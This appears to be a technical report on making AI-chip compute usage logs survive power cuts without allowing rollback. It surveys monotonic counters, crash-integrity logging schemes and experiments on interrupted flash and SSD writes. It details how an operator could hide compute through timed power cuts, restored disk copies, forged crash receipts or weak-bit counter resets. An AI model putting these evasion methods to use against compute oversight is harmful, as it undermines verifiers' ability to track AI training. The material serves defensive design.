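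A second increment fixes this problem. After the first power cut, the checker would resume with the counter at 9, and the leftover "red" state, numbered 8, would be useless. This works because the program can write a state numbered 9 only while the counter is at 8. In an uninterrupted recovery from 7, the counter first reaches 8 during that recovery, so there is only one state 9. Earlier attempts may have left several states numbered 8, but the counter has moved past them.

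#### One changed bit per update

Ariadne needs to change only one bit of protected non-volatile memory per state update, which Strackx and Piessens describe as the theoretical minimum. If no bit changed, the protected memory would be the same before and after the update, and the device could not distinguish an old state from the new one after a power cut.

Incrementing an ordinary binary counter often changes more than one bit. Going from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) changes all four. A Gray code orders the binary patterns so that neighbours differ in a single bit, and in the usual version 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100. Memoir-Basic, the version without the register, writes a new 160-bit summary each time, changing about half the bits. Ariadne therefore causes less wear, and a write that changes only one bit has fewer ways to go wrong when the power fails.

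### Applying the protocols to a usage log

A usage meter's state would include the total charged, the number of the last log entry, and a hash of the whole log. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), on rollback in cloud applications, describes a way to bind such items together. The program reduces all its data to one digest, combines the digest with the counter value, and signs the result. Because one signature covers everything, nobody can pair an old log with a newer total. The protocol could run on an enclosed guarantee processor. Ansari reports a recommendation to base that processor on an open-source security design such as OpenTitan or Caliptra.

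Memoir and Ariadne let a program carry out its last input again after a crash, which is unsafe for recording AI compute use. Repeating a password check is harmless, but an instruction such as "log one hour and let the chip compute" also has an effect outside the protected program. If recovery repeated the whole instruction, the AI chip would get another hour for the same log entry and could use it for different work. By cutting the power near the end of every hour, the operator could keep computing under a single entry and hide up to 92% of the chip's capacity, the same share as when use is recorded after each hour. Recovery must therefore restore only the records, and the chip must reserve a new block before it computes again.

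The reverse mistake would overstate honest operators' use. Ariadne's recovery uses up two counter values without any computing. If each value stood for an hour of use, every crash would add two hours to the total. At three crashes per chip a year, the total for the fleet of 10,000 chips would include 60,000 hours a year of use that never happened, in addition to the unused parts of its reserved blocks.

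To avoid this, the meter needs both a version number and a sequence number. The version number identifies the stored state and rises with the counter, including during recovery. The sequence number identifies a log entry and rises only when the chip reserves a new block.

| Event | Counter and version | Last log entry | Total charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 100 | 100 hours |
| Chip reserves an hour and begins work | 8 | 101 | 101 hours |
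| Power fails after 20 minutes; chip recovers | 10 | 101 | 101 hours |
| Chip reserves another hour | 11 | 102 | 102 hours |

If the recovery software reads entry 101 again, it does not count the entry twice, because the state already includes that number. The verifier can also use the difference between the two kinds of number to estimate roughly how many restarts occurred, although this does not distinguish planned restarts from crashes.

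Two genuine entries can still share a sequence number. If the power fails after the chip stores entry 101 but before the counter advances, that entry never authorises any work, and the chip reuses 101 for its next reservation after recovery. The verifier should count only the entry covered by the hash in the current state. Counting both would overstate the operator's compute use, and letting the operator choose between them would make the trick with the one-hour and eight-hour blocks possible again.

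A meter that follows these rules is less exposed to the password checker's problem. Even with only one increment on recovery, the chip would have done no work under any of the leftover states, so choosing among them could not hide any work. The second increment is still useful because it leaves the chip with a single current total to sign.

### What liveness means for a meter

In these protocols, liveness means only that the device can continue after a crash at any moment, provided the operator's disk still holds what the protocol saved there. No protocol can guarantee that the chip will be available. Parno and colleagues exclude denial of service from their analysis because an attacker can always turn the computer off.

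The operator can also delete every copy of the state. The counter would then show that a state numbered 11 once existed, but not the total it contained. The meter must not run again until someone with authority resets it. If it started a new record at zero, the operator could erase the record of past use by deleting the state.

An honest operator whose disk fails faces the same lockout. Spare copies reduce the risk without weakening security, since the device accepts only a copy with the right number. If the verifier also held a recent copy, only the records since that copy would be missing, and at worst the verifier could treat the chip as fully used for that period.

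### Formal checks on existing programs

A sound protocol does not help if a program uses its counter carelessly. In *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, Jangid, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined three open-source programs written for SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment. They described the core of each program as a set of rules and checked it with Tamarin, which found a flaw in all three. Tamarin searches for a sequence of events that breaks a stated property, or proves that none exists.

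One of the programs was Hyperledger Sawtooth, a blockchain system in which computers compete to publish the next block by each waiting a random time. A protected program issues a certificate when the wait ends, and a monotonic counter is meant to limit each computer to one certificate per round. The program read the counter, compared it with the expected value, issued the certificate, and only then raised the counter. An operator could start two copies of the program, let both read the same value, and get two certificates.

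Sawtooth's developers moved the increment to the beginning, and Tamarin then proved that the program could issue only one certificate per counter value. The proof does not cover crashes that leave a computer without its certificate. If the power failed just after the increment, the counter would already have advanced, and the computer would probably miss that round. A blockchain can tolerate that, but a usage meter that lost its state in the same way would be stuck.

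Another program, SGXEnabledAccess, controls access to data from medical sensors. Two of its threads (strands of the program that run in parallel) could both check a message number before either had updated it, so an attacker could use one message twice. Jangid and colleagues added a lock that lets only one thread at a time check and update the number, then verified the corrected version with a proof. The third program, BI-SGX, stored the link between each data item and its index in an unprotected database, so the operator could answer a request with the wrong item.

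The first two flaws could occur in a usage meter even without a power cut. If two jobs sharing a chip both read the counter at 7, both could begin work under entry 8. To prevent this, the meter has to read the counter, reserve the block and advance the counter as one operation.

This kind of checking also takes expert work. Tamarin does not always reach an answer, and Jangid and colleagues had to supply intermediate results to help it finish.

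### Memory that stores its own protection

Some processor designs build the protection into the memory itself, so that programs can store lasting data there directly. Each stored block has an encryption counter, which changes with every write, and an authentication code, which covers the block. An integrity tree, which is a hierarchy of hashes, covers all the encryption counters, and its root stays on the processor.

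*Persist Level Parallelism* (Freij, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes what happens if a crash saves only some of the updates to the encrypted data, the encryption counter, the authentication code and the root of the integrity tree. If the new authentication code is missing, the processor recovers the right data but rejects them as altered. If the new root is missing, the tree check fails. If the new counter is missing, the data decrypt to the wrong value and both checks fail. All four items therefore have to reach non-volatile memory, and updates to different blocks have to arrive in the right order. If the design of a usage record broke these rules, an ordinary crash could look like tampering.

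Freij and colleagues found that keeping every write in strict order made programs about 30 times slower. They argue that earlier studies underestimated this slowdown because they ignored the order of updates to the tree. When they left the memory that programs use for short-lived working data unprotected, the overhead was 720%. They reduced it to about 20% by overlapping tree updates and letting writes within a group finish in any order. A crash can still interrupt a group, so a meter would have to wait for the whole group to finish before allowing work to start.

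Recovery can also be slow. Zubair and Awad (2019), in *Anubis*, estimated that an earlier design would need 7.8 hours to rebuild the tree for eight terabytes of memory after a crash. Their design keeps a list, which survives power loss, of the encryption counters and tree sections that were in the processor's volatile cache, and repairs only those. In simulation, the repair took 0.03 seconds. The design slowed programs by 3.4%, compared with 63% when the processor immediately saved every change to the tree.

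These slowdowns apply to programs that write to memory constantly. A usage meter might write a few hundred bytes an hour. Even a 30-fold delay to that write would hardly be noticeable, so the meter can use the strictest write order.

### Copies on other machines

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that intercepts a program's disk writes and copies them to backup machines, which also run in trusted execution environments. The paper distinguishes detecting a rollback, after which the program may be unable to continue, from resisting one, which the system does by recovering the lost data.

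They also formally defined what a disk may lose in an honest crash. Programs can require a write to be permanent before they continue. The disk has to keep those writes and everything that had to come before them, but it may lose others. Chu and colleagues proved that Rollbaccine always restores the disk to a state that an honest crash could have left. In most of their tests, Rollbaccine reduced performance by no more than 19%, but a simulated mail server, which makes writes permanent very often, lost 71% of its throughput.

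This guarantee does not prevent the simplest attack on a usage record. Chu and colleagues describe a password checker that answers before saving its count of guesses to disk. An attacker can get unlimited guesses by cutting the power after each answer, before the count is saved. The disk never held the newer count, so this is not a rollback, and Rollbaccine would restore the older count as designed. A meter that recorded work only after it was done would have the same weakness, however many copies of the record it kept.

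Replication also assumes that enough machines survive, but a single operator might own all of them and switch them off together. In that case, Rollbaccine would still detect a rollback but could not recover. For a usage record, at least one copy should be on a machine that the verifier controls.

With remote copies, a message sent before a crash may also arrive after the restart. In *TEE is not a Healer* (2025), each machine has an incarnation number that increases when the machine restarts, and the machines use these numbers to discard replies from before a crash. A chip could include a similar number in its usage reports.

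Sommer and colleagues move the counter to an outside service. Their system can wait for the service to confirm every write, which limits a rollback to undoing one write at most. It can also confirm writes in batches, in which case a crash can return the data only to the last confirmed batch. They measured intervals of 1 to 281 milliseconds between counter updates. If a meter recorded work after it was done, every 281 milliseconds, an operator whose restarts took five minutes could hide less than 0.1% of the chip's capacity.

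An outside counter also avoids wearing out memory on the chip. However, the operator usually controls the network as well as the power. The limit of 0.1% holds only if the chip stops computing when a confirmation does not arrive, and then every network failure would interrupt work.

### What the proofs leave to the hardware

The proofs for Memoir, the SGX programs and Rollbaccine are all about models of a system. They can rule out mistakes in the order of steps, including in crash sequences a tester might never try, but they do not show that a particular chip behaves like the model.

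Each model treats some operations as indivisible. In Memoir's model, a restart can come before or after the program updates its protected memory, but not partway through the update. Tamarin likewise treats everything within one rule as a single step. Chu and colleagues assume that each disk write happens completely or not at all. None of the three proofs covers a torn write to the counter, or a memory controller that reports a write as permanent before it is.

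The proofs also depend on the program matching its specification, because Parno and colleagues proved properties of the specification and not of the C code. The protected part of Memoir was about 1,800 lines of C, not counting borrowed cryptographic software. They did not install the routine that is supposed to save Memoir-Opt's summary when the power fails, so their measurements do not test whether it would run in time.

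Their measurements showed that real security chips can depart from their specification. The TPM standard calls for a limit on how fast software can raise a monotonic counter, partly to keep it from running out. Two of the three chips they tested limited software to about one increment every four seconds. The third, made by STMicroelectronics, appeared to have no limit. Software could push that counter to its maximum value, where it might stop working or restart from zero. A restart would make old states valid again.

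## Whether a log alone can reveal a staged crash

Memoir and Ariadne rely on a small protected memory that the operator cannot roll back. Most logging software has no such memory, so after a crash the verifier has only the log file, any keys still on the machine, and a secret that both sides shared before logging began. A usage meter would be in the same position if it had no protected counter or if a power cut could erase its counter.

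*Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes a crash attack, in which an attacker deletes or alters log entries and then crashes the machine so that the damage looks like an ordinary effect of the crash. The attack works because genuine crashes damage logs too. Computers usually hold new entries in a volatile cache for some seconds before writing them to disk, and a crash erases whatever is still there. A verifier therefore has to excuse some missing entries to avoid accusing honest operators whose power failed, and this leaves room for deliberate deletions.

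### Why a crash defeats forward-secure logs

Secure logs usually give each entry its own key. The machine uses the key to compute the entry's authentication code, derives the next key from it, and then deletes it:

k(i+1) = PRF(k(i), χ).

PRF is a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key, and χ is a fixed constant. Nobody can feasibly compute an earlier key from a later one. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501 and so cannot rewrite the earlier entries, a property known as forward security. The verifier knows the first key and can recompute all the others.

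The current key also shows how long the log should be. If the log ends at entry 400 but the machine holds the key for entry 501, entries 401 to 500 are missing. Some schemes also keep a running authentication code for the whole log, which won't match the log if someone removes the last entries.

However, a crash can destroy the current key. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) explains that the machine has to store the new key and delete the old one, and that the operating system may swap these steps. A crash after the deletion but before the write leaves neither key. The verifier must therefore expect some honest machines to have no key. An attacker can cut off the end of the log, delete the key and crash the machine, and the verifier cannot tell how long the log was.

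### Crash integrity as a game

Blass and Noubir expressed the verifier's tolerance as the cache size cs, the largest number of log entries a normal crash can lose. This number depends on the machine. Avizheh and colleagues put it at about 15,000 for their desktop computer, which logged up to 500 entries a second and could hold them for 30 seconds before writing them to disk.

The verifier does not know which entries were in the cache. If cs is 50 and the log ends at entry 450, the crash may have erased up to 50 later entries or damaged some of the last 50 that remain. The verifier therefore has to treat all 2cs entries from 401 to 500 as expendable. If the log had 500 entries, an attacker could use this whole range by deleting the last 50 and corrupting the 50 before them, which is twice the loss that a real crash could cause.

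Crash integrity means that an attacker cannot get away with more than this. Avizheh and colleagues define it through a game:

1. The logging machine starts with secret keys that the verifier also knows.
2. The attacker chooses events for the machine to log, one at a time, and sees the stored log and its cache after each one, but not the keys.
3. The attacker takes over the machine, reads everything including the current keys, changes whatever it likes, and crashes the machine.
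4. The verifier examines what is left and either rejects the log or recovers a list of entries.

The attacker wins if the verifier accepts a log in which an entry has changed, an entry outside the expendable range is missing, or the whole log has returned to an earlier state. A logging scheme has crash integrity if no attacker with realistic computing power can win with more than a stated, very small probability.

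In Blass and Noubir's original game, the attacker saw the log only once, on taking over the machine, which made the defender's task easier. Avizheh and colleagues use a stronger attacker, which they call adaptive, that can see the log more than once. The adaptive attacker is the right model for a usage meter whenever the log is on the operator's disk, because the operator can copy that disk after every entry.

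### Hiding the order of entries

Blass and Noubir's own system, SLiC, hides which entries are recent. It starts with a file of dummy entries, 32,768 of them in the tests by Avizheh and colleagues. The machine encrypts each new entry, puts it at a pseudorandom position in the file, and moves the entry that was there to the end. An intruder sees only scrambled data in no apparent order.

The verifier has the initial secrets, so it can replay every random choice and work out where each entry should be. Van der Veeken (2018), in *Constructing a Confidential, Authenticated, Forward Secure and Offline Logging Scheme*, explains how this distinguishes a real crash, which affects the latest entries, from tampering by an intruder who doesn't know the order of the entries and so deletes entries at random. In a file of n entries, a single deletion by such an intruder has a 1/n chance of removing the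 intended entry.

An adaptive attacker doesn't need to know the order of the entries. The operator can copy the file when it holds 400 real entries, wait until it holds 500, restore the copy, delete the keys and crash the machine. The old file's entries are all genuine and in their proper places. SLiC also writes to the disk twice for every entry, and a verifier must undo the encryption and shuffling before searching the log.

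### Recovering what a crash destroyed

A later scheme, from Blass and Noubir's *Forward Integrity and Crash Recovery for Secure Logs* (2019), stores the log in a table and spreads each entry over several cells so that the verifier can rebuild it. It combines each new entry with the contents of k pseudorandomly chosen cells using XOR, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Blass and Noubir prove that k can stay the same however long the log grows, and suggest k = 5.

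Blass and Noubir (2021) describe the steps in their patent on the method, *Secure and encrypted logging systems and methods with data recovery*. The machine encrypts an entry with the current key and uses the same key to pick the cells. It XORs the encrypted entry into each of these cells, adds an authentication code to each one, and moves on to the next key. To recover the log, the verifier recomputes all the keys and cell positions from the initial secret and discards any cell whose code is wrong. The remaining cells give linear equations in which the encrypted entries are the unknowns. If the equations contradict each other, the verifier rejects the log, because no crash could have caused the contradiction.

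A log of n entries can lose up to √n of them and still be recovered in full. For a meter that makes one entry an hour for five years, n is 43,800 and √n is about 209. With k = 5, the table takes 12% more space than a plain list. The meter would write to each cell fewer than five times on average over the five years, so wear would be slight if the memory can rewrite single cells. Flash memory would suit the scheme less well because it erases a whole page at a time.

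This limits what an attacker gains from scattered deletions, since the verifier can restore the missing entries whether a crash or a person removed them. It does not stop an operator from restoring an old copy of the whole table. The patent's recovery procedure works out the number of entries from the table itself, so a complete copy saved at entry 400 would decode without error to a log of 400 entries.

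### When nothing trustworthy survives

Avizheh and colleagues conclude that if the verifier cannot trust any key material after the crash, it cannot tell a staged crash from a real one. Suppose one machine logs 400 entries and then crashes by accident, losing its keys. Another logs 500 entries, after which its operator restores a copy made at entry 400, deletes the keys and cuts the power. In both cases, the verifier finds 400 entries and no keys.

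The two machines now have identical contents, so any procedure the verifier runs gives the same result for both, however good the cryptography. The verifier must either accept the machine with 100 entries missing along with the honest operator's, or reject both and so accuse every operator whose machine loses its keys in an accident.

The formal proofs by Avizheh and colleagues are narrower than this argument. They show that an adaptive attacker can break SLiC, as well as any scheme that fails against Blass and Noubir's original attacker. Protected memory does not make the existing schemes secure if the attacker can erase that memory after taking over the machine.

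### Two keys that change at different rates

Avizheh and colleagues propose a second key that changes so rarely that an accidental crash will almost never destroy it. The machine holds both keys in memory that the attacker cannot read until the takeover. The fast key changes with every entry, as in earlier schemes. The slow key changes at random, on average once every m entries, and the machine uses it to authenticate the entry at which it changes.

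The machine decides when to change the slow key by hashing the key together with the entry number and checking whether the result is below a set threshold. The verifier can repeat this calculation, but the attacker cannot, because the machine has deleted the earlier keys. The authentication code at each change also depends on the key that the machine is about to delete. Otherwise, an attacker who had the current slow key could find the last change by trying the key on each recent entry until one matched.

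After a crash, the verifier uses the length of the log to calculate which slow keys the machine could plausibly hold. These are the last key to come into use before the log ends and any that would have come into use within the next cs entries. If the machine holds a different slow key, or none, the verifier rejects the log.

Suppose an attacker removes the last cs + ℓ entries and leaves the slow key alone. The attack succeeds only if the remaining key is also plausible for the shortened log, which requires that the key did not change during the last ℓ entries. Avizheh and colleagues give this bound on the attacker's chance of success:

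(1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1/(⌊cs/m⌋ + 1).

The symbols ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. The left-hand factor is the chance that the slow key did not change in ℓ entries. The right-hand factor reflects uncertainty about which of several plausible keys the machine holds when the attacker arrives, and assumes these keys are equally likely. An operator who waits for pending writes to finish could remove that uncertainty, so it is safer to rely on the left-hand factor alone.

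With m = 100, cs = 50 and ℓ = 500, the right-hand factor is 1 and the bound is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If the meter makes one entry a minute, this attacker would be trying to hide just over nine hours of work, including 50 minutes within the normal tolerance. An operator who tried this on ten chips would have a 94% chance of being caught on all ten.

Smaller deletions are much safer for the attacker. In their tests, Avizheh and colleagues set both m and cs to about 16,000. By their bound, an attacker could remove about 64,000 entries beyond the tolerated loss before the chance of success fell below 1%. At 500 entries a second, that is about two minutes of activity.

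#### The cost of losing an honest machine's key

A smaller m allows shorter deletions to be detected, but it makes a genuine crash more likely to happen while the slow key is changing. Let α be the chance that a crash during a key change leaves neither the old key nor the new one. Avizheh and colleagues calculate that a genuine crash destroys both the fast and the slow key with probability α²/m. But their recovery procedure rejects a log whenever the slow key is missing, so the chance of a false accusation is closer to α/m.

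The table uses cs = 50, an illustrative α of 0.1, and the fleet of 10,000 chips with three accidental crashes each per year. It assumes that every crash happens while the chip is writing an entry. A meter that writes once a minute would be idle most of the time, so it would cause far fewer false rejections.

| Average entries between slow-key changes (m) | Chance of hiding 50 entries beyond the tolerance | Chance of hiding 500 entries beyond the tolerance | Honest crashes wrongly rejected per year |
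|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09% | Practically zero | 300 |
| 100 | 61% | 0.7% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 61% | 3 |

Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several slow keys with different rates, since an accident is very unlikely to destroy them all. The verifier then needs a rule for how many missing keys to excuse. If one surviving key were enough, an attacker would keep the slowest and delete the rest.

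They also consider changing the key exactly once in every block of m entries, at a random point within the block. An attacker then cannot remove m or more entries beyond the tolerance without crossing a key change. For ℓ below m, the chance of hiding ℓ entries beyond the tolerance is (m − ℓ)/(m + cs). With m = 40 and cs = 50, an attacker would have a 22% chance of hiding 20 extra entries and no chance of hiding 40.

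The scheme is fast enough for a meter. The desktop computer took 40 seconds to log about a million entries with it, compared with 95 seconds with SLiC and two seconds with no protection.

### How far the model fits a chip

The impossibility result applies only if nothing trustworthy survives the crash. If the system has a monotonic counter that the operator cannot erase, the verifier can detect deleted entries after a crash by comparing the counter with the last log entry. The verifier still cannot tell whether the operator staged the crash.

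A protected memory that loses its contents in a power cut does not help in this way. Memoir-Opt has to refuse to start when its volatile summary is blank after an unclean shutdown because, by the impossibility result, accepting a genuine crash without the summary would mean also accepting a rollback.

A chip designer can also prevent the key loss that makes the slow key necessary. An ordinary computer can lose its keys because the operating system may delete the old key before it has stored the new one. A meter with its own memory controller can store the new key, read it back, and only then delete the old one. A missing key would then indicate a fault or tampering, and the key could safely change with every entry (m = 1), which makes the bound zero for any deletion beyond cs.

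Avizheh and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the protected keys after a crash, and that the machine must then start a new log with new keys. A usage meter would normally continue the same log. If an operator could read its keys after each power cut, the operator could crash the chip at entry 400, copy the log and the keys, let the chip continue to entry 500, and then restore both copies, erasing the last 100 entries. The meter's keys must therefore stay secret through every crash, or the chip must agree on new ones with the verifier after each restart.

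#### A smaller cache

A meter writes so rarely that cs can be very small. If it writes one entry an hour and each entry takes 30 seconds to reach permanent memory, the cache never holds more than one entry. The verifier then has to treat two entries as expendable. If the chip records work after doing it, an operator could hide up to two hours of work per crash. With three crashes a year, that is up to six hours, or 0.07% of the chip's annual capacity, and extra crashes would let the operator hide more.

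Van der Veeken describes a log that allows only one unfinished update, so the verifier can distinguish precisely between damage a crash could cause and other damage. Each new entry also changes the authentication code of the entry before it, and the last entry carries a different kind of code that acts as a seal. Cutting off the end of the log leaves it without a valid seal. A crash can interrupt only the writing of the new entry or the change to the previous one, which gives five possible results. The verifier treats any other damage as tampering.

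The list of five assumes that the memory either completes each write or leaves no trace of it, and that a crash does not harm data the device was not writing at the time. The seal also does not protect against an operator who copied the storage earlier, because the old copy has its own genuine seal. Van der Veeken also notes that flash memory is poor at overwriting small pieces of data. A second version of the design avoids overwriting but is less secure.

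#### A copy outside the operator's control

Avizheh and colleagues mention that an outside record, such as a blockchain, could also show how far the log had reached, though the machine would have to update it very often. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for industrial controllers that reduces the number of updates. Each device sends numbered reports on the state of its software to a central computer, which signs them in batches at regular checkpoints.

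When a device restarts, it can start with new keys, and any reports since the last checkpoint are lost. The central computer then signs a statement with the numbers of the last report it received and the last one it included in a checkpoint. If the two numbers differ, the verifier can tell that reports are missing. Das and colleagues also offer a way to resume safely after a restart, using a TPM counter that can only increase.

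A verifier could use numbered reports from AI chips in the same way. If each chip reported its last entry number once a day, an operator could delete at most one day's entries without contradicting a report. The chip would have to stop if no acknowledgement arrived, as with an outside counter.

### Who decides which damage to excuse

The verifier's tolerance for crash damage becomes a weakness if the operator can influence what it accepts. *Forward Secure Sealing* describes logging in Ghaf, a software platform that runs several virtual machines on one host. By default, Ghaf seals its logs every 15 minutes with keys that move forward, and checks them every hour. An unclean shutdown can leave a log archive that fails the check, so the system writes a "receipt" containing the archive's hash and the reason for the damage, and the checker then disregards the failure.

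The receipts are plain text files with no authentication. According to the documentation, someone with full administrative rights can alter a sealed archive and add a receipt that matches the altered version, which turns a failed check into a pass. The documentation recommends checking an exported copy on another machine, using a backup of the verification key stored away from the host. The forged receipt does not affect that check, but the check cannot show whether a crash or a person damaged the archive.

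Ghaf's seals come from journald, the standard logging service in modern Linux systems. Dörre and Ottenhues analysed journald's sealing and found several vulnerabilities, one of which let an attacker forge past entries without the checking tool detecting it. The problems arose from differences between the mathematical model of the cryptography and the way journald used it. A usage meter could have the same kind of flaw even with a proof of crash integrity.

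Newer proofs do not always consider crashes. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) defines security through a game in which the attacker tries to pass off altered logs as genuine. The game includes no crashes, and the verifier always receives a final authentication code for the whole log. The paper's system, Nitro, keeps the current code in volatile memory and occasionally saves an encrypted copy. The encryption prevents an attacker from cutting the log short and reusing an old code. A power cut would erase the current code, and the proof does not cover a verifier who lacks it.

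### Work that never reached the log

In all these games, the attacker wins only by changing or removing something that the machine has already logged. The definition doesn't cover computation that the machine has yet to log. If the operator cuts the power before the machine logs it, no entry is missing and the keys still match the entries.

Zhao and colleagues describe a similar gap in computer security logs, which they call the tamper window. Many systems queue events and write them to the log later, so an intruder who gains control quickly enough can alter the queue. Entries can also disappear without an attacker. Under heavy load, the other logging systems that Zhao and colleagues tested lost between 31% and 98% of their events, while Nitro lost almost none.

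If a usage meter records each hour only after it ends, an operator can hide work by cutting the power before the entry is written. With a five-minute restart, this can hide up to 92% of a chip's capacity, which can be far more than the deletions that crash integrity prevents. Even a log with perfect crash integrity would still pass every check. Reserving an entry before the work starts closes this gap, because the operator would then have to delete an existing entry to hide the work.

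## Experiments that interrupt power during a write

Reserving compute protects a usage record only if the reservation is safely in memory before the work starts. The protocols that keep a counter and a log in sync also assume that each write either completes or changes nothing. Researchers have tested real memory by cutting or lowering its power during writes, and this assumption often failed.

### How a stored bit can become ambiguous

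Flash memory and EEPROM store each bit as electric charge in a floating gate, an insulated part of a transistor. To read the bit, the chip compares the cell's voltage with a threshold.

Tseng, Grupp and Swanson (2013) explain in *Underpowering NAND Flash* that a flash chip writes to a cell in small steps: it adds some charge, checks whether the cell has reached its target, and repeats. Writing a page takes 0.3 to 2 milliseconds. If the power fails partway, the charge can stop very close to the threshold between 0 and 1, and slight electrical noise or a change in supply voltage then determines how the cell reads.

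In *Tears for Fears*, Marty, Granier and Delion (2024) call this a weak bit. They studied contactless cards, which draw their power from the reader's radio signal. Weak bits were more likely to read as 1 when the card was further from the reader, probably because the card then ran at a lower voltage. An operator who controls a chip's power supply might be able to influence its weak bits similarly.

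If the power fails while a monotonic counter is changing from 7 to 8, the counter might read 8 after one restart and 7 after the next. The chip would accept state 8 and then the older state 7, so the record would roll back even though nobody had altered the protected memory. Memoir's proof does not cover this case.

A power cut could also leave the counter at a number that is neither the old count nor the new one. In ordinary binary, going from 7 to 8 changes four bits, and their cells do not all cross the threshold at the same moment. Herrmann and Teuwen (2021), in *EEPROM*, illustrate how a byte passes through several wrong values while the chip erases it.

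An interrupted write can damage older data. Many flash chips keep two bits in each cell and assign them to different pages, so writing the second page disturbs the charge that represents the first. Tseng and colleagues lowered the supply voltage of five flash chips during their operations. On one chip, a drop to 1.8 volts at certain moments in a second-page write corrupted 25% of the bits in the first page, which the chip had already finished writing. *Understanding the impact of power loss on flash memory* (2011) had found that a later power cut does not always cause fewer errors, and had reported the same kind of damage to first pages from complete power failures. A meter should therefore write each new entry in a different block of memory from the last complete entry.

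### Power cuts on solid-state drives

Zheng, Tucek and colleagues (2016) tested 17 solid-state drives (SSDs) from six manufacturers in *Reliability Analysis of SSDs Under Power Fault*. They built a circuit that cut the power at random moments while the drives were handling many small writes. Each 4-kilobyte record contained its intended location, a timestamp and a checksum (a short value that reveals accidental changes). After more than 3,000 cuts, 14 of the 17 drives had lost or damaged data that should have survived, and some showed more than one kind of damage.

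| Damage | Drives affected | What it would do to a usage record |
|---|---|---|
| Writes missing or out of order | 9 | A reservation disappears, or the counter and log disagree |
| Torn writes | 3 | An entry is partly old and partly new |
| Random wrong bits | 3 | An entry fails its authentication check |
| About 30% of the data inaccessible | 1 | A large part of the log is missing |
| Drive no longer detectable | 1 | The whole record is lost |

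Three drives produced the torn writes, 72 in 441 cuts. Two of these drives were the most expensive in the test. Every torn write affected the last record before the cut, which is the record an operator would want to damage in a usage log. The drive with inaccessible data failed after eight cuts, and the drive that could no longer be detected failed after 136.

Some of the errors came from Linux rather than the drives. The version used in the main tests had a bug in how it told drives to empty their caches. When Zheng and colleagues retested six drives with a corrected version, three no longer lost or reordered writes. Two of those three had shown no other fault, so the count of 14 overstates the number of faulty drives. The other three still made these errors, but less often. On one, the share of power cuts that caused them fell from 100% to 4%.

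*Understanding the Robustness of SSDs under Power Fault* (Zheng, Tucek and colleagues, 2013) reported faults in 13 of 15 drives. The later paper extends that work, so the two results are not independent.

In *Investigating Power Outage Effects on Reliability of Solid-State Drives* (2018), Ahmadian, Taheri and colleagues tried to make power failures more realistic by switching off the drive's power supply and letting the voltage fall, rather than disconnecting the drive instantly. They tested six drives, two each of three models, in thousands of cuts. In one experiment, with more than 300 cuts during 24,000 requests, each cut damaged about two writes on average when the workload included writes.

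A power cut could destroy data that the drive had confirmed as written about 700 milliseconds earlier. This figure is a maximum in the paper's abstract but an average in its main text. Turning off the drives' volatile cache did not prevent the losses.

If 700 milliseconds were the maximum, a chip that started work as soon as the drive confirmed a reservation could do at most 0.7 seconds of work before the reservation was safe from a power cut. With a five-minute restart, an operator who exploited this repeatedly could hide about 0.2% of the chip's capacity. The meter could prevent this by reserving each block a few seconds before the previous one ran out and waiting a few seconds after every restart before allowing work.

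More recent evidence is more limited. Neowin's *Beware* describes an informal test from February 2022 in which Russ Bishop pulled the power cable from four newer drives. Two lost data they had confirmed as stored. Bishop tested only one drive of each model, so the test gives little indication of how common the problem is, but it shows that newer drives can still have it.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) points out that the standard command for emptying a drive's cache still reports success, without doing anything, if the drive has no volatile cache or has it turned off. A report of success therefore does not prove that the command moved any data into permanent storage.

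### Protected counters on contactless cards

People often pull a contactless card away from the reader too early, so some cards have counters designed to survive an interrupted write. The *EEPROM* slides describe a tag that keeps its counter in two slots, each with a byte that marks its value as valid. The tag updates one slot at a time and uses the higher valid value. If the power fails during an update, the other slot should still hold the previous count. A separate command reports whether an interruption has occurred.

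Herrmann and Teuwen nevertheless reset such a counter by exploiting weak bits. They also defeated three other protections on various tags, including bits that should be writable only once. An automated attack on one tag's write-protection settings worked about 85% of the time and took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

Marty and colleagues broke a different two-copy counter. It counts down, and the card takes the lower copy as the current value. When the card accepts a new value, it overwrites only the higher copy, so no single interrupted write can restore an earlier count. The attack relied on weak bits and a series of interruptions. A usage meter must also withstand repeated power cuts, because an operator can restart a chip as often as it likes.

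The researchers timed each interruption to cause a particular error, so these experiments are a guide to what a determined operator might achieve, but they do not show how often an accidental interruption would damage a counter.

Cards can also fail because they record an event too late, as in the password-checker attack that Chu and colleagues describe. Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, discusses the same weakness in a competitor's card.

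### Keeping a valid copy

In intermittent computing, a small device runs on energy from sunlight, vibration or radio waves and routinely loses power. It saves its progress in checkpoints, which are copies of its current state in non-volatile memory. *Benchmarking and Configuring Security Levels in Intermittent Computing* (Krishnan and Schaumont, 2022) considers an attacker who, much like an AI chip's operator, can turn the device on and off at will and alter most of its stored data.

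*Secure Application Continuity in Intermittent Systems* (Suslowicz, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) protects checkpoints by alternating between two copies. Each copy has a counter and an authentication code, and each new code also covers the code of the previous checkpoint. The device writes the new state first and its authentication code last. If the power fails before the code is complete, the new copy fails its check and the device uses the previous one. The secret key and the counters stay in a small memory that the attacker cannot access.

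This protection raised the energy needed to restore a checkpoint from 3.79 microjoules to 42.96 with an encryption circuit and 57.02 with software encryption. The increase matters for a device powered by a small solar cell but would be negligible for an AI chip.

Krishnan and Schaumont compared four published methods. Only their own, described by Krishnan, Suslowicz and colleagues in *Secure Intermittent Computing Protocol*, both rejected old checkpoints and always kept a valid copy. They measured the protection's energy use with a steady external supply, so those measurements don't show how well it survives interrupted writes.

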